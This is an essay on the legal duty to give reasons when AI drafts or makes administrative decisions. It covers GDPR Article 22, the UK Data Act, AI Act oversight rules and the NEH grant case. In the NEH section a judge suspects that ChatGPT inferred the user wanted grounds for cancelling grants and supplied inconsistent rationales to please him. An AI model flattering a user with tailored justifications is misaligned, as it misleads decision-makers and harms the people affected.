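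An experiment with American federal judges supports the complaint about human transparency. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn gave judges 55 minutes to decide a simulated war crimes appeal. They varied whether the defendant was sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant, and whether precedent supported the lower court. Sympathy strongly affected the decisions, while precedent had no detectable effect. Yet the judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy without mentioning the defendant's personal characteristics.

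In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since overtaken by much stronger ones, and compared it with the 31 judges. Unlike the judges, GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done. Changing the prompts did not make it behave more like the judges. Whether this makes GPT-4o better or worse than the judges depends on whether one thinks sympathy ever belongs in judging. The study mainly compared outcomes, so it gives only indirect evidence about the quality of written reasons.

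*Vavilov and Generative AI*, in the Alberta Law Review, cites recent experiments in which models given the parties' submissions and the relevant law produced persuasive, legally grounded reasons. Earlier scholars had assumed that AI could not meet the Canadian standard because it could not give reasons and its workings were opaque. The experiments remove the objection that AI cannot give reasons, but they make another objection to AI drafting more pressing.

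### A good letter for either answer

If a model can write a persuasive refusal and an equally persuasive approval from the same file, a persuasive refusal is weak evidence that refusing was right. An official could decide the case by tossing a coin, then ask the model for a letter justifying the result. Both possible letters would cite the medical report accurately and apply the correct test, so either would be adequate if judged by its text alone.

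The objection is weaker when the evidence points only one way, because the letter for the wrong answer must then misstate or omit something, and a careful reader with the record can find it. The coin matters most where the law gives officials discretion or the evidence is evenly balanced. Pesch notes that administrative law often allows more than one lawful outcome, so these cases are not rare. The problem also predates language models, since lawyers routinely write good arguments for either side.

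A text now reveals less about the person who signed it. The edits in *Andre* proved that the judge had read the brief, and Groves's disagreements with the family suggested independent thought. A model can produce these signs on request, by rejecting one of the winner's minor arguments or adding a paragraph in a plainer style. The tests in *Cojocaru* and *Medpro* both rely on the text to show that a judge thought about the case, so they become less reliable when software can imitate that evidence.

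A supporter of the adequate-text view can fairly reply that the coin toss is unlawful on other grounds, because the official never exercised the power to decide. But this means that good reasons on paper cannot be the only safeguard. A single letter also cannot reveal inconsistency. Pesch warns that a model may give different answers to the same file, which could breach the principle of equal treatment. A claimant would discover this only by comparing letters, and people rarely see each other's.

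### The benefit refusal

On the adequate-text view, the ninety seconds do not matter. The official has given reasons unless the letter contains an error about the law or the evidence. The claimant's lawyer should therefore examine the medical report instead of the computer log. If the report describes only the claimant's good days and the letter presents them as typical, the claimant can challenge the refusal on that ground, however long the official spent on the letter.

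A claimant whose evidence could support either answer gets much less from this approach. The lawyer may find nothing wrong with the letter, even if the official would have signed an approval just as quickly. *Cojocaru* might help that claimant more than the adequate-text view would. Even if a court gave the official the same presumption it gives a judge, the log could rebut it, because a reasonable person who knew about the ninety seconds might well conclude that the official never considered the claim.

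## The view that a tested system can replace reasons in each case

People who hold the tested-system view think that test results can replace reasons in each case. An agency can learn how often its decisions are wrong by testing them on cases where it already knows the right answer. A refusal letter doesn't contain that information, however good its grounds sound. On this view, the agency justifies its software once, by showing what the software is for and how well it performs. After that, it owes a person it decides against only evidence that it applied the software correctly. The view suits scoring systems particularly well, because they produce no argument that the agency could put in a letter.

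### Justifying the system once

The fullest legal version of this view is in Coglianese and Lehr's *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), which is about American agencies. They deliberately took the hardest case, in which the software's output alone determines the result. They first argue that American courts have never demanded a complete account of how officials reached a decision, so judges presumably don't need a complete account of how an algorithm reached one.

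Their next step is to ask what the courts do demand. An agency that uses software to make general rules must justify the outcome it told the software to predict, defend the trade-offs in the design, and show that the software works. An agency that decides an individual's case must do more, because the Constitution's guarantee of due process applies. Coglianese and Lehr think it could probably satisfy that guarantee by giving the person:

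- the data it holds about them, so that they can correct mistakes;
- the system's error rate on a set of test cases;
- proof that the system ran properly in their case.

Supporters of this view compare a tested system to a thermometer. An inspector who fines a restaurant for storing food too warm must show that the thermometer is accurate and that somebody used it correctly, but doesn't have to explain the physics.

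Coglianese and Lehr cite *Alaska v. Lubchenco* (2011) as evidence that judges would accept a tested system in place of reasons in each case. A federal agency had listed the beluga whales of Cook Inlet as endangered, using a statistical model that predicted a 26% risk of extinction within 100 years. Alaska complained that the agency had picked one of 31 models without explaining why. The judge upheld the listing because outside scientists had reviewed the model and nobody had proposed a better one. But the case doesn't fully support Coglianese and Lehr's view, because the agency had to make a finding about a whale population, which is what the model forecast, while a benefits agency has to make a finding about one person.

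Two courts responded differently to secret scores used in decisions about individuals. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a judge consider a secret risk score at sentencing, partly because the defendant could check the answers and public records behind it. The score was only one factor in the sentence. In Houston, a school district used secret software to rate teachers and dismiss those with poor ratings. A federal judge let the teachers' due process claim proceed towards trial in 2017, because without the formulas and code their scores were "impervious to challenge". Coglianese and Lehr reply that the district might still have won at trial by disclosing enough non-secret information.

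They also accept some limits. An agency acts unlawfully if it conceals that software made a decision and offers no valid reasons of its own. Many agencies may lack staff who understand the policy choices hidden in a system's design. Courts have so far deferred to human experts and might defer less to software.

Coglianese restated the argument in a stronger form in 2026 in *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*. He argues that if tests show a tool decides better than people, an agency that deliberately refuses to use it would almost certainly be acting arbitrarily. But he limits the argument to recurring tasks, because an agency can't test a tool this way on others. ChatGPT will recommend a national limit for ozone pollution and give plausible reasons, but the government sets only one such limit, so nobody can measure how often the answer is right. The agency would have to do the usual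 analysis of health effects and alternatives itself.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made a similar argument about medicine in 2019. London argues that people expect experts to explain themselves because experts in fields such as structural engineering know the relevant causes well, but that doctors often lack this knowledge. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and lithium for half a century without an explanation of its effect on mood.

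Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more breast tissue would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials proved them wrong. London concludes that where causal knowledge is poor, tested accuracy should matter more than explanation. A hospital that chooses a less accurate system because it is easier to understand will miss diseases that the more accurate system would have caught.

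London sets strict conditions, which are that regulators limit each system to the specific task on which researchers have tested it, and that hospitals compare it with ordinary care in trials and keep checking it as practice changes. In one case that shows why the task matters, a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The rating was accurate because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, but a doctor who used it to decide who needed intensive care would have endangered these patients. London attributes the danger to using a prediction for the wrong purpose. The researchers who reported the problem, however, preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of this debate, opposes black boxes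 that act autonomously in medicine, but not every tool that lacks an explanation.

The argument is persuasive about explanations, but a legal duty usually concerns reasons. Whether a drug lowers a patient's blood pressure doesn't depend on what anyone believes, but whether a claimant qualifies for disability benefit depends on what the statute says. An agency can't test its software until people have applied the statute to a sample of claims and decided which should succeed, and those people need reasons for their decisions. Using a tested system can therefore reduce the number of claims that someone has to reason about, but not to zero.

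### Proof that everyone got the same rule

Even a claimant who trusts the test results may doubt that the agency used the tested system on their claim. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes a technical answer that aims for "procedural regularity", which means that the agency fixed its rule in advance and applied it consistently to everyone.

First, the agency publishes a cryptographic commitment to its rule, a short piece of data that works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the rule from it, and the agency can't later substitute another rule without being caught. For each claim, the agency also publishes commitments to the data it used and the decision it reached. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that applying the committed rule to the committed data gives the committed decision. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the rule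 or the claimant's medical history. If the claimant sues, a court can order the agency to reveal the rule, the data and the decision.

Researchers have since extended the method to machine learning. *FairZK* (2025) describes how the owner of a secret model can prove that the model meets a numerical standard of fairness. Each person could then check that the same model decided their case.

This method secures one benefit of giving reasons, the commitment to decide the next similar case the same way, more reliably than an official's memory could. But a rule that refused everyone born on a Tuesday would also pass if it were applied consistently. Kroll and colleagues say that their method doesn't show that a rule is lawful or sensible, and that publishing a rule is no substitute for reviewing particular decisions.

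Old test results also become harder to rely on whenever an agency updates its model. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, suggests that a material change to the model should require a new procedure. Caputo also wants judges to check whether an agency has audited its AI for quality, fairness and accuracy, instead of deferring to the agency's expertise.

### What a fraud flag justifies

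Suppose 10,000 people claim a benefit and 2% of the claims are fraudulent. A tool flags 90% of the fraudulent claimants and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Honest | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Of the 670 people flagged, 180 are guilty, or about 27%. The tool classifies almost 95% of all claimants correctly, but most of the people it flags are innocent because honest claimants greatly outnumber fraudulent ones. The 95% figure is also a poor guide to the tool's value, since a tool that never flagged anyone would be correct for about 98% of claimants.

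The tool still gives the agency a good reason to investigate the flagged claims first. If investigators picked 670 claims at random, they would expect to find about 13 frauds instead of 180. The agency can defend this choice with the table alone, as long as investigators don't start by assuming that a flagged claim is fraudulent.

The table doesn't justify refusing any one of the 670 flagged claimants. Each is about 13 times as likely to be guilty as the average claimant, but is still probably innocent. If the agency refused them all, it would wrongly cut off 490 people to stop 180 who are guilty.

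Michigan's unemployment agency used software to find claimants guilty of fraud. According to Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, the agency accused nearly 40,000 people this way, with an error rate of 93%. They argue that due process requires an agency to test such a system before using it, because courts must weigh the risk of a wrongful refusal and cannot do so until someone has measured it. They read a Michigan ruling, *Bauserman*, as holding that untested automated decisions violated the state constitution. In a parallel federal case, the judges based their decision largely on the wording of the letters that claimants received, and paid little attention to how the agency had designed and supervised the software. This supports the tested-system view, because a court that reads only the letters may never discover that a system is wrong most of the time.

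But Ho and colleagues treat testing as one requirement of due process, not as a replacement for the others. They note that dignity, transparency and public trust are at stake as well as accuracy.

### One person and an average

A more accurate tool would reduce the difficulty. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest claimants, it would flag about 10 innocent people along with the 180 guilty ones, so about 95% of those flagged would be guilty. Many human officials probably do worse. But the 10 innocent people would get the same notice as the guilty, and knowing that about 5% of flags are mistaken would not help any of them show that their own flag was a mistake.

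Coglianese and Lehr would let affected people check their data for errors, but that doesn't help when the system draws a foolish conclusion from correct data. The Center for Progressive Reform describes an Arkansas algorithm that reduced an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". The patient could easily have refuted that reason, but only after learning what it was.

The law often requires a finding about the individual too. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court said that an official who stops someone's welfare payments should state the reasons and indicate the evidence relied on, but need not write a full opinion. To deny benefits under a statute that pays people who cannot work, an agency has to find that this claimant can work, and a system's error rate is not evidence of that. The *State Farm* test also requires judges to check whether an agency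 relied on a forbidden factor or ignored an important one, and The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (2026) notes that they may be unable to tell when the system is a black box. Deeks's *Judicial Demand for Explainable AI* (2019) argues that judges should insist on some explanation of the algorithm when they assess an agency's reasons.

Test results can also become outdated. If only 0.5% of claims were fraudulent, the tool in the table would flag about 45 guilty people and 498 innocent ones. The share of flagged people who were guilty would fall from 27% to about 8% without any change in the software. During the pandemic, some state unemployment agencies received up to 33 times as many claims as normal, and tests on claims from an ordinary year would have been a poor guide to a tool's performance on them.

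Defenders answer that human reasons also rest on generalisations. An official who refuses a claimant for being able to walk 200 metres is assuming that people who can walk that far can usually work. The claimant may be an exception, just as an innocent person may have the same data as a guilty one. Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, stress that human officials make well-documented errors, so the fair comparison is between software and real officials. Ho and colleagues report that in 2023, American agencies decided nearly half of their refusals of food assistance improperly or without adequate notice.

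This answer defeats the idea that officials judge individuals purely as individuals, but it does less to justify withholding the ground for a decision. A claimant who knows about the 200 metres can reply that the walk leaves them in bed for two days, and the official then has to deal with the exception, but a claimant who knows only their score and the error rate can't make that reply. Human error is a strong argument for testing officials as well as software, but it doesn't explain why someone who loses should be given less to respond to.

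### The benefit refusal

The ninety-second signature would not trouble Coglianese and Lehr much. They treat a decision as the algorithm's if its output is the only justification, even when an official formally approves it. The quality of the letter would also matter little to them, because the agency would rely on its test results.

The claimant's lawyer should therefore ask how often the language model wrongly recommends refusal, and whether the agency measured that rate on the version it used in this case. The agency handles thousands of disability claims, so it could have tested the model on them. An agency setting an ozone limit could not do this, because it has too few similar decisions to test on. If the disability agency never tested the model, the refusal is unjustified on this view, even if the letter is flawless and the claimant can in fact work.

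The agency should also have tested the model together with the officials who sign its letters. Ho and colleagues recount that the American tax authority tried out software in 1989 to guide its telephone staff and reported a 21% improvement in accuracy. Government auditors then found that the authority had not checked whether the staff used the software properly, or at all.

If the agency has good results from such a test, the refusal stands unless the claimant finds an error in the data. But if the claimant's condition varies from day to day and the test included few people like that, a low overall error rate could hide a high one in this group.

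## The view that a person can adopt what AI has drafted

Under the adoption view, a language model may draft the reasons, which become valid when the accountable person reviews and adopts them. In Pesch's building permit example from European law, the model's refusal became the official's own once the official had checked it properly and agreed. Much current regulation also relies on having a competent person between the software and the people it affects.

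### What adoption is supposed to preserve

Ministers already answer for letters that civil servants wrote, and nobody thinks this makes the letters invalid. The signature shows the claimant who is responsible. An official who has read and accepted a ground also knows what it is and can apply it to the next claimant. Because the official adopts the reasons before the letter goes out, they are the agency's reasons at the time of the decision, and a court has no cause to reject them as an afterthought. Unlike an error rate, they give the claimant a ground to dispute and a person to dispute it with.

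The agency also saves time. Suppose an official needs 40 minutes to read a claim and 80 to write the letter. If a model writes the letter and the official spends 10 minutes checking it, each claim takes 50 minutes instead of two hours. The adoption view can justify this saving because the official has still read the whole file. An official who signs after ninety seconds saves about 48 minutes more, but only by leaving the file unread, which the view can't justify.

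If writing is what tests a conclusion, an official who adopts a draft loses the best chance of finding a mistake. That loss is real but perhaps smaller than it seems, because an official who reads the medical report first can test the draft against it. Telling a review from a formality is a harder problem, and several legal systems have now tried to define the difference.

### Article 22 and the token gesture

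Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

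The scope of the article depends largely on the word "solely". If one click by an employee took a decision outside the article, the right would be worth very little. The European data protection authorities therefore said in their guidelines that human involvement must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London councils, quotes this test and describes an Austrian case in which the court looked for evidence of meaningful involvement. The court gave weight to advisers' training in independent assessment, routine scrutiny of results, record-keeping, discussion of the outcome with the person concerned, and a right to independent review.

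The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), said in 2019 that reviewers should have a healthy scepticism of the AI system, some idea of how often it is wrong, and confidence that nobody will penalise them for overriding it (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making*, 2019). An official with full legal power to reject a draft may still sign it if they have to explain every rejection to a manager in writing.

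Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed to stop treating it as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to the proposal. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states left the change out of a draft compromise.

### When a score is already the decision

The EU's Court of Justice went further than the guidelines in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the score to banks. A woman identified as OQ wanted to see the data it held about her and have it erased, but the regional data protection authority refused to order this. A court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

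Noguera explains in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21* (2024) that SCHUFA supplied the credit score but a bank employee made the final decision on the loan, and that companies had generally assumed Article 22 did not apply when a human took the last step. The judges held that the score was the decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. They relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

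Their main worry was circumvention. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency could produce the decisive number without meeting any of the article's conditions. The customer could not demand an explanation from the agency, because it had supposedly decided nothing, and the bank generally would not have the information to give. In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, the subject of *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the court took up the separate question of what explanation people can then demand. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also addresses that question.

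Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding. Applying the ruling elsewhere therefore requires evidence of how often people follow the output. Even that evidence is ambiguous, because if a tool is right 98% of the time, careful reviewers will agree with it about 98% of the time, and so will reviewers who never open the file. The ruling avoids this difficulty because its test is how much the outcome depends on the score, regardless of what the employee was thinking.

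The case also involved three parties, whereas there are only two when a benefits agency runs its own model. Noguera expects the ruling to matter in health, insurance, housing and employment. Its reasoning also seems to extend to a model that drafts a refusal, since a recommendation to refuse is closer to a decision than a probability is, but a court would have to decide whether it does.

### The UK's new test

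The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the SCHUFA ruling came too late to bind its courts. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

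Organisations may now make most significant decisions by software alone, as long as they:

- give the person information about the decision;
- let the person make representations about it;
- let the person obtain human intervention;
- let the person contest it.

Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data, including health data. An organisation that uses such data needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest. If it relies on public interest, the decision must also be necessary for a contract, or a law must require or authorise it.

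The Act does not define the central phrase, and Article 22D lets a minister make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that particular cases do or do not involve a meaningful human part. In principle, a government could declare a very quick review sufficient. The Act already sets a lower standard for the intelligence services. The equivalent rules do not apply to their decisions if the process includes an opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence the decision, apparently even if nobody uses it.

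The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance dated 31 March, sets out the test in more detail for everyone else. The reviewer should assess the decision while this can still affect the outcome, be able to influence it, and have the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer should also be suitably trained in the system's logic, limits and risks, and consider the data and factors behind the decision. This applies to every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Having someone design the system or type in the data is not enough either. The organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

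The guidance is not yet final. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May and planned to publish the final version in winter 2026. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). On 13 November, its report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code is to follow, and it will carry more weight because the regulator takes such codes into account in enforcement. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reports that the regulator was also collecting evidence for the code about AI agents, which act on someone's behalf with little supervision.

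### The AI Act and Canada's directive

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build "high-risk" systems, which include software for deciding who gets public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

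Being able to remain aware of a bias is a modest requirement. A warning on the screen might satisfy it, even if everybody clicks past it. Article 14 also doesn't generally require anyone to check each case, although two people must confirm certain biometric identifications.

The EU has postponed these duties too. According to Cooley, a law firm, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI in regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. Cooley's table gives 2 August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) mentions that date when discussing systems already on the market, as the original Act did. If the date applies only to those systems, a benefits agency that buys a new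 system in 2028 must comply at once, while one that keeps an old system has until August 2030.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the federal Treasury Board issued in 2019, requires more human involvement in decisions with greater impact. Departments answer a questionnaire that places a system at one of four impact levels. Software may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but at the two higher levels people must intervene at specific points and a human must make the final decision.

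| | Who reviews | Authority | Information | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with guidelines | Someone competent to change the decision | To change it | All the relevant data | Before the decision is final |
| UK Article 22A, with draft guidance | A trained and qualified person | Discretion to alter the outcome | The data and factors used; the system's logic and limits | Before the decision applies, in every case |
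| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers chosen by the organisation using the system | To disregard, reverse or stop | The system's abilities and limits; automation bias | While the system is in use |
| Canada's directive, upper two levels | An official | To make the final decision | Training on the system | At set points and at the end |

None of the four sets a minimum time for a review or a maximum number of cases per reviewer.

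### How a nominal reviewer changes the rules

Under Article 22 and its British replacement, an organisation has fewer duties if a person took a real part in the decision. Shoosmiths notes that the old law therefore gave organisations an incentive to design human involvement into their systems. This is harmless, even useful, if the reviewer properly considers the decision. But a nominal reviewer costs less, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the review was real.

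The best evidence that this happens comes from recruitment. Inside Privacy reports that the ICO talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of them said that their software only supported decisions, but *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's resulting report, found that they were often using it to make decisions. In its case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every score, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, although a human clicked the button. One hiring round can therefore contain both solely automated decisions and decisions with meaningful human involvement, with the rejected candidates getting no real review.

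Those candidates are worse off than if the employer had openly left the decision to the software. They would then have had a right to information, a chance to respond and a person to reconsider the decision. Because the employer believes a person decided, it offers them none of this. The ICO says employers must either give every candidate a real review or provide these safeguards.

Surveys may miss this problem. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites one in which only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024. It notes that many organisations label their systems "decision support" instead. It infers that automated decisions are uncommon, because many systems keep some human involvement. The recruitment findings make that inference doubtful. In another survey cited in the assessment,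 84% of organisations using AI said they check its output and 67% reported significant checking, but an employer whose managers glance at red scores might well say it checks the output.

Shoosmiths expected the incentive to disappear for much public-sector work once the new law allowed automated decisions. It has probably weakened, but the safeguards still take staff time, and an agency that can point to a reviewer still benefits under the stricter rules for health data. The ICO finished talking to employers before the new articles took full effect, so its findings can't show whether behaviour has changed.

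Adding a human reviewer also doesn't free public bodies from every duty. Shoosmiths points out that when an authority uses personal data for a public task, people may object, and the authority must then stop or show compelling grounds for continuing. Somebody has to consider the objection, though perhaps only as a complaint about the general practice. Canada's directive avoids more of the problem by covering systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, so adding a reviewer does not exempt a system.

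### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has described a different danger, in which a human operator takes the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice in flying manually at altitude, lost control. Much of the blame went to them, although automation had helped to put them in that position.

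An official who must sign 200 drafted letters a day is similarly exposed. If one letter is badly wrong, the agency can use the signature and the training record as evidence that the official should have caught it. The official is then held responsible for having signed, in line with the adoption view, even though they could not have prevented the mistake.

Defenders can answer that under data protection law the organisation, rather than the official, carries the main liability. People harmed by a breach claim compensation from the organisation, and the regulator fines it. But the official can still be dismissed or publicly criticised. A better reply is that a signature should carry responsibility only if the signer had enough time and information to check the draft and was free to refuse it. The ICO's criteria cover most of these conditions, but the main omission is time. An agency that sets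 a quota of 200 letters a day has in effect decided how carefully officials will read them, and should be held responsible for that decision. Experiments can test whether reviewers still miss errors when they have enough time.

### The benefit refusal

The official who signed after ninety seconds did not adopt the reasons. Unlike the personal-reasons view, the adoption view doesn't require anyone to work out the grounds afresh. An official should read the medical report, compare it with the draft and consider the claimant's main argument, but may then sign the same letter unchanged. If the first official had read the file and decided to refuse before asking for a draft, checking the letter carefully would have been enough.

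In the UK, the claimant's lawyer could argue that the refusal was solely automated. The official had authority to change it and may have had the training, but could hardly have considered the relevant data in ninety seconds. The lawyer should ask for the agency's record of the review and for figures on how often officials depart from the model's recommendations.

If the argument succeeds, the agency also faces restrictions on using the medical report, because it is health data. Without the claimant's explicit consent, the agency would have to show that the law required or authorised an automated decision and that a substantial public interest justified using the data. It would also owe the claimant the four safeguards, including having a human look at the case again. The official can't repair the original decision by reading the file now and confirming the result, because the ICO's draft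 requires human involvement before the decision applies to anyone.

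## Government decisions: whether an official or the machine decided

When someone challenges a decision that software helped to produce, the government usually answers that an official made it and points to the signature. Judges tend to accept this, because they presume that officials do their jobs. On 7 May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal district court in Manhattan did not accept it in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

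The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds scholarship, museums and archives. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 of its grant holders received letters cancelling grants worth over $100 million in total. The letters carried the name of the agency's acting chair, but emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony later showed that two outsiders had chosen which grants to cancel, partly by asking ChatGPT about them.

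### How ChatGPT sorted the grants

Congress gave the chair of the NEH the power to award the agency's grants, but the chair must first hear from a council of private citizens with expertise in the humanities. In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end, as far as the law allowed, grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". NEH staff rated each grant made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable.

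Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh first met the agency's leaders on 12 March. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the president had created to cut spending. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or reviewed humanities projects before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality" and sorted the results under headings that included "Craziest Grants".

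Fox then turned to the grants that NEH staff had marked as not applicable. For each one, he gave ChatGPT the short project description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested a yes or no followed by a brief explanation, in fewer than 120 characters. He didn't define DEI, and he admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

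Few projects in the humanities are wholly unrelated to culture, history or identity, so the question caught a great deal. ChatGPT's answers included these:

| Project | Explanation for answering yes |
|---|---|
| A history of how the plastics industry got cities to rewrite their building codes | The description shows the industry influencing city officials |
| An edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | It "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" |
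| Digital copies of Boston Pops radio concerts from 1958 to 1979 | Sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes DEI |
| Repairs to a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | The work celebrates the architecture and culture of the period |
| A whaling museum's pavilion for a full-size whale skeleton | The museum wants an inclusive experience for visitors |

The answers were also inconsistent. ChatGPT answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, because the project would recognise their contributions. It answered no for a programme for veterans and others in West Texas to read books about war, because the programme "focuses on veterans". An official who had given that reason would have had trouble refusing the first project. McMahon concluded that the only difference was that one project concerned Asian Americans.

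She also suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that the user wanted grounds for cancelling grants, and supplied them to please him. That is a guess, and ChatGPT's answer of "no" for the West Texas programme counts somewhat against it. A simpler possibility is that the words "at all" set a very low threshold, which ChatGPT applied literally.

Fox copied the explanations word for word into spreadsheets, in a column headed "DEI Rationale", and combined them with the staff's ratings. By the judge's count, 1,057 grants ended solely because of a DEI label. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but the government could not name one grant that he had spared after disagreeing with its explanation. When lawyers questioned him, he defended some of the labels, agreeing, for example, that a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust was related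 to DEI. His agreement doesn't show that he had considered the point when he compiled the list.

### A signature that other people typed

The acting chair, Michael McDonald, did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT, and he testified that he did not consider AI appropriate for the job. When lawyers showed him some of the explanations, he agreed that they made no sense or gave no reason to end the grants.

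McDonald tried to save some projects. On 1 April he emailed Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant if the spreadsheet's explanation showed no DEI component. But he added, "Either way, as you've made clear, it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation. On 31 March, Fox had told McDonald that they were "getting pressure from the top", which Cavanaugh later admitted was untrue and a tactic to speed things up.

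DOGE staff drafted the letters, typed McDonald's signature and sent them from an address outside the agency. McDonald testified that he had been "the final decider", but he could not say why some grants were spared and others were not. McMahon called the signature a "fig leaf" and found that his only decision had been to let DOGE use his name.

The letters did give reasons. In one version, the agency told grant holders that their projects no longer suited its needs and priorities, that they had materially failed to comply with the terms of their grants, and that the money would go towards the president's agenda. The letter did not mention DEI, DOGE or ChatGPT. Nobody had checked whether the recipients had complied, so that ground had no basis. A scholar who disproved it would still not have known the actual reason, which was a sentence in a spreadsheet the scholar had never seen.

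### Twenty-seven documents

The scholars and their associations sued in May 2025. The government gave the court 27 documents, all from the NEH, as the record of the decision. In an order of 18 December 2025, McMahon found that they contained no explanation from the time of how the grants were selected, who applied the criteria or what that person read. She could not test the decision under *State Farm* without this material, and she would not let the government substitute a justification written later.

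Four days later, McMahon (2025), in *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, called the record "far from complete" and found that the government had not reviewed the files in good faith. She gave the government until mid-January to search properly and until the end of the month to let the plaintiffs question four officials (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, *The Authors Guild v. NEH*, 2026). The government produced about 3,700 more documents. It withheld another 96 as privileged until she ordered it to hand them over, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

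The new emails and testimony were the first material in the official record to reveal the use of ChatGPT. In July 2025, McMahon had ruled that the plaintiffs had not yet shown they were likely to prove that DOGE acted without authority. After seeing the new evidence, she found no real dispute that it had. The plaintiffs also added a claim of discrimination, which relied heavily on Fox's search terms and ChatGPT's explanations.

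### What the judge decided, and what she left open

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds:

- It violated the First Amendment by cancelling grants because of the views it thought they expressed and because it associated them with the Biden administration.
- It violated the equal protection component of the Fifth Amendment by selecting grants according to race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation.
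- DOGE officials had no authority from Congress to identify, select or direct the termination of NEH grants.

None of these is a ruling on the duty to give reasons. American judges normally enforce that duty through the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute behind the *State Farm* test. McMahon did not decide the plaintiffs' claims under that act, because recent emergency orders from the Supreme Court had made it doubtful that a district court could hear them. The December order about the missing documents comes closer, but it concerned what the government had to produce, and she did not decide whether the reasons were adequate.

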